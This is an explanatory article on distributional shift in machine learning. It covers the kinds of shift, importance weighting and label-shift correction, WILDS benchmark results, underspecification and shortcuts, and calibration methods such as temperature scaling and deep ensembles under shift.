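# Distributional shift: when AI systems meet conditions unlike their training

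## What distributional shift is and how to identify the kind

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is also called distribution shift or dataset shift. Most deployed systems eventually encounter some of it. For example, a hospital replaces its scanners or a bank starts lending in a new region, and the model keeps applying patterns from the old data. The standard test, in which developers measure accuracy on data they held back from training, does not catch this because the held-back data comes from the same source as the training data.

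*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists distributional shift as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It describes developers who train a model on one distribution, p₀, and use it on another, p*. A distribution here means how often each combination of input and right answer turns up. The developers have plenty of labelled examples (inputs with the right answer attached) from p₀, but few or none from p*. They want the model to perform well on p* most of the time, and they want some signal when it performs badly, so that the system can act conservatively or call on a human.

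"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional cleaning robot as its running example. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use harsh materials that would do a lot of harm in an office, and one that has never encountered a pet may try to wash it with soap. The paper also gives a real example: some of its authors had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings transcribe noisy speech badly, yet with high confidence. Misplaced confidence causes much of the harm, because nobody sends a medical diagnosis for review if the classifier reports near-certainty. Researchers measure the loss of accuracy on benchmarks such as WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. They study misplaced confidence as a problem of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To repair a model, a deployer first has to work out what changed.

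### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the input, such as an X-ray, and y for the right answer, such as "pneumonia". The probability of meeting a given pair factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

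In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. The mix of patients changes, but a given set of readings still implies the same probability of each outcome.

In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. More people are ill, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.

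In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of American names for soft drinks. The same drink is called "soda" in one state and "pop" in another, so a model that learned one region's vocabulary gives wrong answers in another region.

The categories are not fully separate, because label shift also changes p(y | x). As Lipton and colleagues point out, a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month but can be much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Someone who tracked only p(y | x) would report concept shift and retrain the model, when correcting for the new disease rate would have been enough. A rule of thumb from earlier work on causality is to assume label shift when the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the answer. The type of data is also a clue. According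 to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is common in computer vision, since people label pictures consistently, while changes in p(y | x) are common in tables of records, which often lack relevant variables.

### Label shift in numbers

A hypothetical test catches 90% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. Its developers try it on 1,000 patients, half of them ill. It flags 450 of the ill and 50 of the healthy, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. A clinic then uses the test to screen 1,000 people, of whom 10 are ill. It flags 9 of the 10 ill people and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of the 108 positives are right, or about 8%. The test has not changed, and its overall accuracy is still 90%.

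If the clinic knows the new disease rate, it can correct the output by multiplying the old probability of each answer by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to one. For a positive result, "ill" gets 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 and "healthy" gets 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198. The corrected probability of illness is 0.018/0.216, which is the same 8%.

The clinic usually does not know the new rate, but Lipton and colleagues showed how to recover it from unlabelled data. Under label shift the test's error rates stay the same, so if a share π of the people are ill, the share who test positive must be 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π). The clinic observes 10.8% and solves for π = 1%. With many possible answers, the single equation becomes a system of linear equations. Its coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for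 each correct answer.

The method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate. It fails if the model's outputs do not separate the classes, or if a class that appears in use was missing from training. It can also need a lot of data. With 1,000 people, the estimate of 1% in this example has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

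Suppose now that a model serves two groups of people, and that the mix changes while its accuracy on each group stays the same.

| Group | Share of training data | Share in use | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 95% | 0.56 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 5 |

On data like the training data, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In use, it is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. Accuracy falls because group B, on which the model was always poor, now makes up half of the cases instead of a tenth.

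A developer who knows the new mix can predict this without any new labels. Importance weighting gives each old labelled example the weight w(x) = p*(x)/p₀(x), which is how common that input is now relative to before. An example from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and one from B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the weighted accuracy on the old examples is 77.5%. The developer can also use these weights in training to make errors on group B count more.

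Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Of 1,000 labelled examples, only 100 come from B, and they carry half of the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 360 examples of the new population. If B had made up 1% of the training data, the figure would be about 40. If B had been absent, there would be no examples from it to weight. Amodei and colleagues note more generally that the variance becomes very large, or even infinite, unless p₀ and p* are close.

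Retraining with weights can also lose its effect in neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting had a significant effect early in training, but that after enough training, the weighted and unweighted networks were indistinguishable for most of the weights they tried. Some forms of regularisation, which penalise large parameters, restored part of the effect. Weighting therefore looks more dependable for predicting a deep network's accuracy than for improving it.

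### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Both calculations relied on an assumption about the kind of shift. Covariate shift is the assumption that p(y | x) has stayed the same, but nobody has observed y in deployment. Unlabelled inputs provide information only about p*(x), however many arrive. Amodei and colleagues therefore call the assumption untestable, and they regard this as a particular problem for safety because a model can then fail silently.

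The disease test shows how much the kind of shift can matter. The clinic sees 10.8% positive results where the developers saw 50%, and its unlabelled records would be identical under label shift and covariate shift. If this is label shift, 1% of the people are ill and a positive result means an 8% chance of disease. If it is covariate shift, with the test result as the input, a positive result still means a 90% chance of disease and a negative result a 10% chance, so 18.6% of the people are ill.

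Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment unless the assumptions about the shift uniquely identify p*(y | x), even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Every method that estimates accuracy without new labels relies on some such assumption, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does too.

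Label shift is somewhat easier to check. If it holds, the new inputs must be a mixture of the inputs typical of each answer, so the share of positive results in the example must be between 10% and 90%. A large clinic where only 4% of results were positive could rule out label shift. A share within the range does little to confirm label shift, though, because the clinic would see the same 10.8% under covariate shift.

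Sometimes the data shift because of a recording error, even though the population has not changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them likelier to leave, or because a failed database join fills in zeros for people who are listening as much as ever. The team simulated both cases and used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When behaviour had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that the score had stayed the same. With the broken join, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change, and the right response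 would have been to repair the join.

Unrecorded variables cause problems that are harder to resolve. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts which households receive food stamps, a form of American food aid. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with the same recorded attributes can get different answers in different states. If the data leaves out those rules, this looks like concept shift. Reddy and colleagues show that when a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the answers, a change in it can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once.

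Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that such omissions are almost inevitable with language models. To compute importance weights for text, an analyst turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and compares how common each representation is in the old and new data. The weights cannot reflect anything the representation loses, or any fact outside the text, such as who wrote it. In the example of groups A and B, a representation that failed to separate the groups would give every example a weight of 1. The predicted accuracy would stay at 91.5%, although the true accuracy was 77.5%.

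Lin and colleagues found that a standard correction for observed shift gave overly optimistic estimates when they evaluated GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on mathematics. The old data were competition problems from the MATH dataset, which they expected the model to have seen in training, and the new data were altered versions of those problems. The estimates were further off when the logic of a problem had changed than when only surface details such as the numbers had. Most of the simpler language models they tried for computing the correction's weights detected almost no difference between the original problems and the logically altered ones.

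Their answer is a bound on the error. The estimate from the representation differs from the estimate with every relevant variable by at most

ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The analyst can compute σ, which measures how poorly the representation predicts the model's errors, and ν, which reflects how far the old and new data overlap. The other three terms describe the omitted variables: how much they would add to the prediction of errors (C_Y), how much they would change the weights (C_D), and how closely those two effects go together (ρ). Without labels from deployment, the analyst has to guess these three terms, but can anchor the guesses by deliberately hiding a known variable and measuring the effect. The impossibility result therefore still applies, but the bound replaces the assumption that nothing is missing with an explicit guess about how much is. When Lin and colleagues trained models against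 the bound on two real text datasets, moderately pessimistic guesses improved performance on the new data, but beyond a certain point more pessimism made it worse.

### Routes that assume less

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were looking for methods that avoid such strong assumptions. One is to specify a model only partly. In a linear regression, an analyst can assume that the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise that averages zero at every input, and assume nothing else about the noise. That is enough to identify the weights, which minimise the squared error even if the distribution of inputs changes. Econometricians have many such tools, but it was unclear whether they would scale to complex tasks.

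A more practical approach is to train on many different distributions, in the hope that a model that works well on all of them will also work well on a new one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports that one author found this worked in speech recognition, but it still calls for stress tests on data substantially different from any of the training sets.

A system that detects unfamiliar inputs can ask a human, though it may be unclear what to ask and there may not be time. It can also act conservatively or gather more information. For example, a robot in a noisy room could move closer to the person speaking.

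### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that separates label shift from covariate shift in medical images without new labels. It first tests whether the model's outputs or the image features differ from those of a reference set. If they do, it estimates the new disease rate, resamples the reference images to match that rate, and compares again. If the features no longer differ, the cause was the disease rate. If they still do, the images themselves have changed, perhaps along with the rate. With 1,000 new images, the procedure correctly identified label shift 95% of the time and mixtures of label and covariate shift 85% of the time.

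Those are good figures, but the researchers created the shifts by resampling, and the procedure had no option to report concept shift. If doctors revised the criteria for a diagnosis while the images stayed the same, it would not detect the change. Roschewitz and colleagues also warn that correcting for a new disease rate when the real cause is a new scanner may drastically degrade the model's calibration.

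Some labels from deployment allow a firmer diagnosis. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume there are enough labels to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one. They compare the model's error rates before and after the shift on inputs that are common in both populations. A difference on these inputs must come from a change in p(y | x), and they attribute the rest of the performance drop to the changed mix of inputs.

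The researchers tested this method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. One model was trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy on the general population was 69%. The method attributed the loss in accuracy to the different mix of inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy to 80%. Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, so the data had no older people to reweight. Training on new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. A third model, trained in West Virginia, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Much of the loss came from a change in p(y | x), the relationship between the inputs and employment. The researchers had left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When they added education, a model trained only on West Virginia data reached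 70% accuracy in Maryland.

If the mix of inputs has changed, the old data cover all of the new inputs, and there is good reason to think the same input still has the same answer, the deployer should reweight the old data. If the answers have changed in frequency but each still produces the same kind of input, correcting the base rates is enough and takes little effort. If the right answers themselves have changed, or the new inputs lie outside the old data, the deployer should first check for a broken pipeline or a missing variable, then collect new labels and retrain the model. When the diagnosis is in doubt, labeling a small random sample from deployment is probably the best first step. In the example of groups A and B, 200 labels would estimate the accuracy to within about six percentage points, which is enough to tell 77.5% from 91.5% without any assumption about the kind of shift.

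## Measuring the loss of accuracy and training to reduce it

A deployer who has some labels from the new setting can compare the model's accuracy there with its accuracy on the usual test. The difference can mislead, because the new cases may be harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of European fields and then used on photographs of North American fields. If the North American wheat grows more densely, any model would miss more heads there, including one trained on North American photographs.

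The fair comparison is therefore with a model trained on the target domain and tested on the same images. The target domain often has too few labels to train such a model. A practical substitute is to replace part of the original training set with the same amount of target data, then test on the rest of the target data. This may understate the loss of accuracy a little, since the comparison model has to fit both domains.

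The test set should consist of whole domains that are absent from the training data. If tissue samples from one hospital end up in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures how well the model fits that hospital's data. Evaluations should report results for each group separately, because a good average can hide a group for which the model is almost useless.

A comparison model can help show whether a gap in accuracy comes from having too little data on one group. Koh and colleagues trained a model on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy to predict whether a pedestrian whom police suspected of carrying a weapon had one. At a threshold that found 60% of all the weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, but only 13.5% of the Black pedestrians did. When the researchers trained a model on Black pedestrians alone, the figure was 13.1%, which suggests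 that too little data on that group did not cause the gap. They concluded that the records for some groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and that reweighting could not fix this.

### Real shifts in the WILDS benchmark

WILDS has ten datasets: animals in camera-trap photographs, tumours in tissue, cells after genetic treatments, properties of molecules, wheat heads, toxic comments, land use and poverty from satellite images, product reviews, and code completion. Five of them test models on unseen domains. The dataset of toxic comments tests subpopulation shift, in which every group appears in training but the model has to do well on the worst one. The other four combine both problems. These are the results of standard training on five of the datasets:

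| Task | What the out-of-distribution test measures | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection | Accuracy at a new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animal species | Macro F1 on new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Land use | Accuracy in the worst region, in later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Code completion | Accuracy on class and method names in new repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

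Macro F1 averages the F1 score over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. For toxic comments, the in-distribution figure is the average over all comments.

The tumour model was trained on slides from three hospitals, and the main difference at the new one was probably how the laboratory stained and scanned its slides. To test whether the new hospital's slides were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This is encouraging for a hospital adopting such a model, because adding one labelled slide recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

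The satellite model learned from images taken before 2013 and had to sort images from 2016 onwards into 62 kinds of building and land use. Koh and colleagues report that it was 55.3% accurate on the later images in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. On images from before 2013, it had been 69.1% accurate in Africa, better than in the Americas. Breaking down the older data by region would therefore not have revealed the gap, which appeared only on the later images.

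Worst-region accuracy fell by 26 points between the two periods. A model trained partly on later images reached 48.6%, so about 16 of those points come from the shift and the rest may reflect harder images. Scarce data does not fully explain Africa's result, because Oceania also had few images and its accuracy fell much less. Koh and colleagues suspect that label shift contributed, since the African images contain far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities.

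WILDS includes only datasets with large drops in accuracy, so it does not show how often shift causes trouble. WILDS also reports several real shifts that did little harm. A model trained on New York street scenes to recognise which of nine kinds of object were present, such as buses and traffic lights, was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% accurate in California. Another model scored slightly higher on images taken outside daytime hours than on a mixture of day and night. Earlier research had found that models did get worse at night when they had to draw a box around each object, so the loss depends on the task as well as on the change in the data. A model that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews lost little accuracy over time. It was trained on reviews written up to 2013, and on reviews from 2014 to 2018 it was never more than about one point behind a model trained on those years.

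### Synthetic corruptions

Collecting labelled data from new hospitals or countries is expensive, so many researchers alter existing test images instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and compression, to images from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Each corruption has five levels of severity. To score a network on one corruption, researchers add up its error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network. The average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, so AlexNet's is 100%.

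ResNet-50, a later network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7. It also misclassified fewer clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich looked only at the errors that corruption added, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks did better in fog largely because they were better at recognising objects in general.

ImageNet-C isolates one cause of lost accuracy at a time, so it is useful for finding a specific weakness, but it does not predict well how a model will perform in new hospitals or countries. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can stay accurate on corrupted images and still fail on a different dataset, and that one method improved robustness on a standard image benchmark but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

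### When the usual test predicts accuracy elsewhere

If the usual test at least ranked models correctly for new conditions, a developer could keep using it to choose between them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that it often does. When they plotted accuracy on the old data against accuracy on the new data, the models fell close to a straight line:

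Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data gets about 82% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 88%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for a re-collected ImageNet test set and 98.4% for the satellite images. Changing the network's size, the training time or the amount of training data changed a model's accuracy on both the old and new data, but the model stayed on the line.

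Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. The push will almost certainly not affect a linear classifier trained only on the old data, because in so many dimensions it is nearly at right angles to any direction the classifier uses. The accuracies of such classifiers then fall on a line with slope α/γ. This result may not hold if an adversary chooses the push, or if the model was also trained on other data that contains information about the push.

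The tumour data did not follow a line at all. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. For small images with Gaussian noise, a kind of random speckle, the line explained only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the images, meaning the same pattern of variation across pixels.

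The models that score best on the old data can even score worst on the new. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this can happen when noisy training data is combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends the idea to deployers who have no labels for their new data. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which needs only inputs, and uses the resulting line to estimate the line for accuracy. This pattern has been observed but isn't guaranteed, so a new hospital should still label a sample of its own cases.

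### Shortcuts and underspecification

One reason models fail in new conditions is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Relying on the ink improves accuracy on any test set from the same clinics, but in use the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has a reason to draw the marks.

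D'Amour and colleagues argue that shortcuts of this kind are only part of the problem. Often the training data would also support a good model, but many models do equally well on the usual test, and training returns an arbitrary one. They call this underspecification, after systems of equations with more unknowns than equations. They retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The retrained models scored about the same on the usual test, but their scores on stress tests diverged in every application.

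Retraining with several seeds helps to find the cause. If every run fails in the same way, the training data probably rewards the wrong feature, and the developer has to change the data, for instance by cropping out the ink. If the runs differ, some may already be good, and the developer needs a test to identify them. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests that score each group separately, tests on shifted data, and tests that change one detail that should not affect the answer and check whether the answer changes.

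The tumour models appear to be underspecified. When they were trained with the same settings but ten different random seeds, their accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some did well everywhere, but Koh and colleagues could not reliably identify them from the training and validation data, even though the validation data came from yet another hospital. The problem was milder in most of WILDS. Excluding two datasets whose scores are based on small groups, the average standard deviation was 2.6 points on new domains and 2.0 on familiar ones. Koh and colleagues suggest that training on many domains may have helped.

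### Training methods designed for shift

Several methods use domain labels during training to discourage shortcuts. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use features for which the same final decision rule works best in every domain. For example, if one clinic marks suspicious lesions with ink and another marks none, ink predicts cancer only at the first clinic. The best rule for using ink therefore differs between the two, and IRM penalises that difference. CORAL, a simpler method, penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features.

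Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, changes what training minimises. If L_g is the model's average loss on group g and p_g is that group's share of the training data, the two objectives are:

Standard training: minimise Σ p_g · L_g

Group DRO: minimise max L_g

In the earlier example, groups A and B make up 90% and 10% of the training data. Suppose one model is 95% accurate on A and 60% on B, and another is 90% accurate on A and 75% on B. If each error counts as a loss of 1, standard training favors the first model because its average accuracy is higher (91.5% against 88.5%), while group DRO favors the second because it is more accurate on its worst group. If half of the people the model is used on belong to B, the second model is also more accurate overall (82.5% against 77.5%).

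A common test for Group DRO is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with altered backgrounds, in which the background serves as a shortcut. WILDS is a harder test because its shifts come from real applications. These are the out-of-distribution scores, on the same measures as before:

| Task | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
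| Animal species | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Code completion | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The methods clearly helped only with toxic comments, where the worst group was a minority already present in the training data. Even there, Group DRO's accuracy on the worst group was 22 points below the average accuracy of standard training. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on this dataset to training on more minority examples. On the tumour and satellite data, tuning led to the weakest available penalties for CORAL and IRM, which suggests that stronger ones would have done more harm.

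In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had similarly found that well-tuned standard training was hard to beat on DomainBed, a collection of tests on unseen domains such as cartoons and photographs. For tuning, choosing models by their accuracy on familiar domains worked better in DomainBed than using a separate unfamiliar domain, but in WILDS the unfamiliar domain worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues point out that WILDS tends to have many more domains, and that those in DomainBed can be very unlike each other.

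More specific remedies have worked better when the cause is known. For tumour slides, developers can vary the stain colours at random during training, so that colour is no longer a reliable cue. Koh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this closed the gap on a variant of the same data. Miller and colleagues found that strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, greatly reduced the spread between tumour models but did not eliminate it.

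Broader data also helps, though the gains vary. When Koh and colleagues trained a review model on four product categories instead of one, with the same number of reviews, accuracy on most unseen categories rose by a point or two. Pretraining extends this approach by first training the network on a large general dataset. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet did better on both old and new data. On satellite images, the relationship between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data was the same as for other models, so the pretrained networks were more accurate but no more robust than their accuracy on old data would predict. On camera-trap photographs, the relationship was different. The researchers guess that ImageNet's many camera angles help with a new camera trap but not with satellites, which always look straight down.

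Fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained network further on the task's own data, can undo some of the benefit. Miller and colleagues applied some networks to small images without fine-tuning, and these lost less accuracy on a new test set than fine-tuned networks with similar scores would have.

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in deployment, for example by recalculating the averages a network uses to normalise its features. It can correct for a simple change, such as a scanner that produces brighter images, but it cannot detect a change in the right answers without labels. A small or unusual batch of inputs can also make the model worse.

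### Language models and clinics in 2026

Today's language models have far broader training than the networks in WILDS, but developers still fine-tune smaller ones for particular groups of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied what happens when those users change. The study used English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024, along with the responses. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data from one period, user group or region, then tested each on prompts from another. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to compare each model's responses with those of a model trained on data from the same setting as the test prompts.

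The models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. Those tested on later prompts lost 44% of the time and won 37%, while those tested on a new user group or region lost about 88% and won 1% or 2%. These rates count losses regardless of margin, so a model that lost most comparisons may have been only slightly worse.

Part of that difference probably comes from the study's design. In the tests over time, the comparison model was trained on both the earlier and later months, so the two models could share much of their training data. In the tests between user groups, they shared none. Frequent users also tended to reuse templates, so the training data for a comparison model trained on the same users may have included near-copies of the test prompts. By one measure, prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods, yet the loss rate between user groups was twice as high.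 The study is good evidence that data from the intended users is valuable, but weaker evidence that a model becomes much less useful when its users change.

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that assesses risk in pregnancy. Researchers developed it on Asian benchmark data and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random high-risk patient above a random low-risk one, fell from 0.964 to 0.865. At a threshold that classified 80% of low-risk patients correctly, it identified 95.7% of high-risk patients in the original data but only 74.5% in Nigeria.

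For the third of patients with the highest blood glucose, the model's AUROC was much worse, at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.430 to 0.732), so it may have done no better than chance. It wrongly flagged two thirds of the low-risk patients in this group. It would be hard to train a good Nigerian comparison model on only 382 records, and some of the fall in AUROC may be because the cases were harder. The choice of training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on one public collection had an AUROC of 0.920 there, compared with 0.816 for those trained on another.

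## Checking whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong

A model that loses accuracy in a new setting can still be safe to use if its confidence falls too, because a person can then check the doubtful cases. Amodei and colleagues called for models that give this kind of warning in 2016. Researchers have since tested how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy under shift, and have built separate detectors for inputs unlike the training data.

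### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 95%, and 51 of those (85%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 60%, and 22 (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

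A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. In the clinic where 1% of people are ill, a program that gave everyone a 99% chance of being healthy would have an ECE of zero but would not identify anyone who was ill. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, which penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones.

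The number of bins also affects how well calibrated a model appears. With few predictions in each bin, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and larger ones for less accurate models. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that for one family of networks, the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

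### Temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these logits, z, into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number, T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

With logits of 2 and 0, a model is 88% confident at T = 1 and 73% confident at T = 2. Developers choose the T that best fits some held-out labelled data. Changing T does not affect the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as the simplest way to correct a network's confidence and often the most effective. However, the held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, and the same T may not suit data from another source.

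Two other methods average several predictions. The first, Monte Carlo dropout, builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random units after training. It runs each input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the results. The second, a deep ensemble, averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

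Disagreement between networks can signal unfamiliar input. Suppose three networks have learned to tell cats, dogs and horses apart, and are shown a picture of a goat. One gives 95% to "cat", another 95% to "dog" and the third 95% to "horse", and each splits the remaining 5% evenly. Each network is confident, but their average is about 33% for each answer. Training pushes the networks to agree on inputs like the training data, but D'Amour and colleagues found that their behaviour on other inputs depends partly on their random starting weights. The signal fails if the networks share a mistake. For example, three skin-lesion networks that all relied on surgical ink would agree about any lesion with ink around it.

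### How confidence holds up under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on images, text and ad clicks. The images came from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They altered the images with 16 types of corruption, each at 5 strengths, as in ImageNet-C. For ad clicks, they used 37 million records and replaced categories with random ones at increasing rates, to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

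Accuracy and calibration worsened with shift for every method. The table gives the median ECE across the altered versions of each dataset, then the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
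| Ad clicks | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.085 / 0.116 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images and under mild corruption, but its calibration error grew quickly as the corruption became more severe. On ad-click data, it did worse than no correction. A developer who checked calibration only on the usual test data would have had no warning of these failures.

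Ensembles did best on most measures. On ad clicks their ECE was no better than that of a single uncorrected network, but they had the best median Brier score (0.366, against 0.385 for the single network and 0.373 for dropout). Dropout did better than ensembles once the researchers had randomised more than 60% of the categories.

The researchers used ten networks per ensemble and found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so the gain does not come simply from size. However, five networks need five times the computation and storage of one. Dropout stores only one network but still has to run it many times.

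In an experiment on text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. No answer could be right for these, so they checked whether the predictions became less certain. Only the ensembles were consistently less certain about the posts on other topics. Two methods that needed less computation, because they modelled uncertainty only in the network's last layer, did worse than the uncorrected network and gave more wrong answers with high confidence.

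The ranking was different on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. When the researchers rotated or shifted the digits, the best method was stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's parameters. It was the least accurate method on the ordinary test, and the researchers could not get it to work well on larger problems. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on larger problems.

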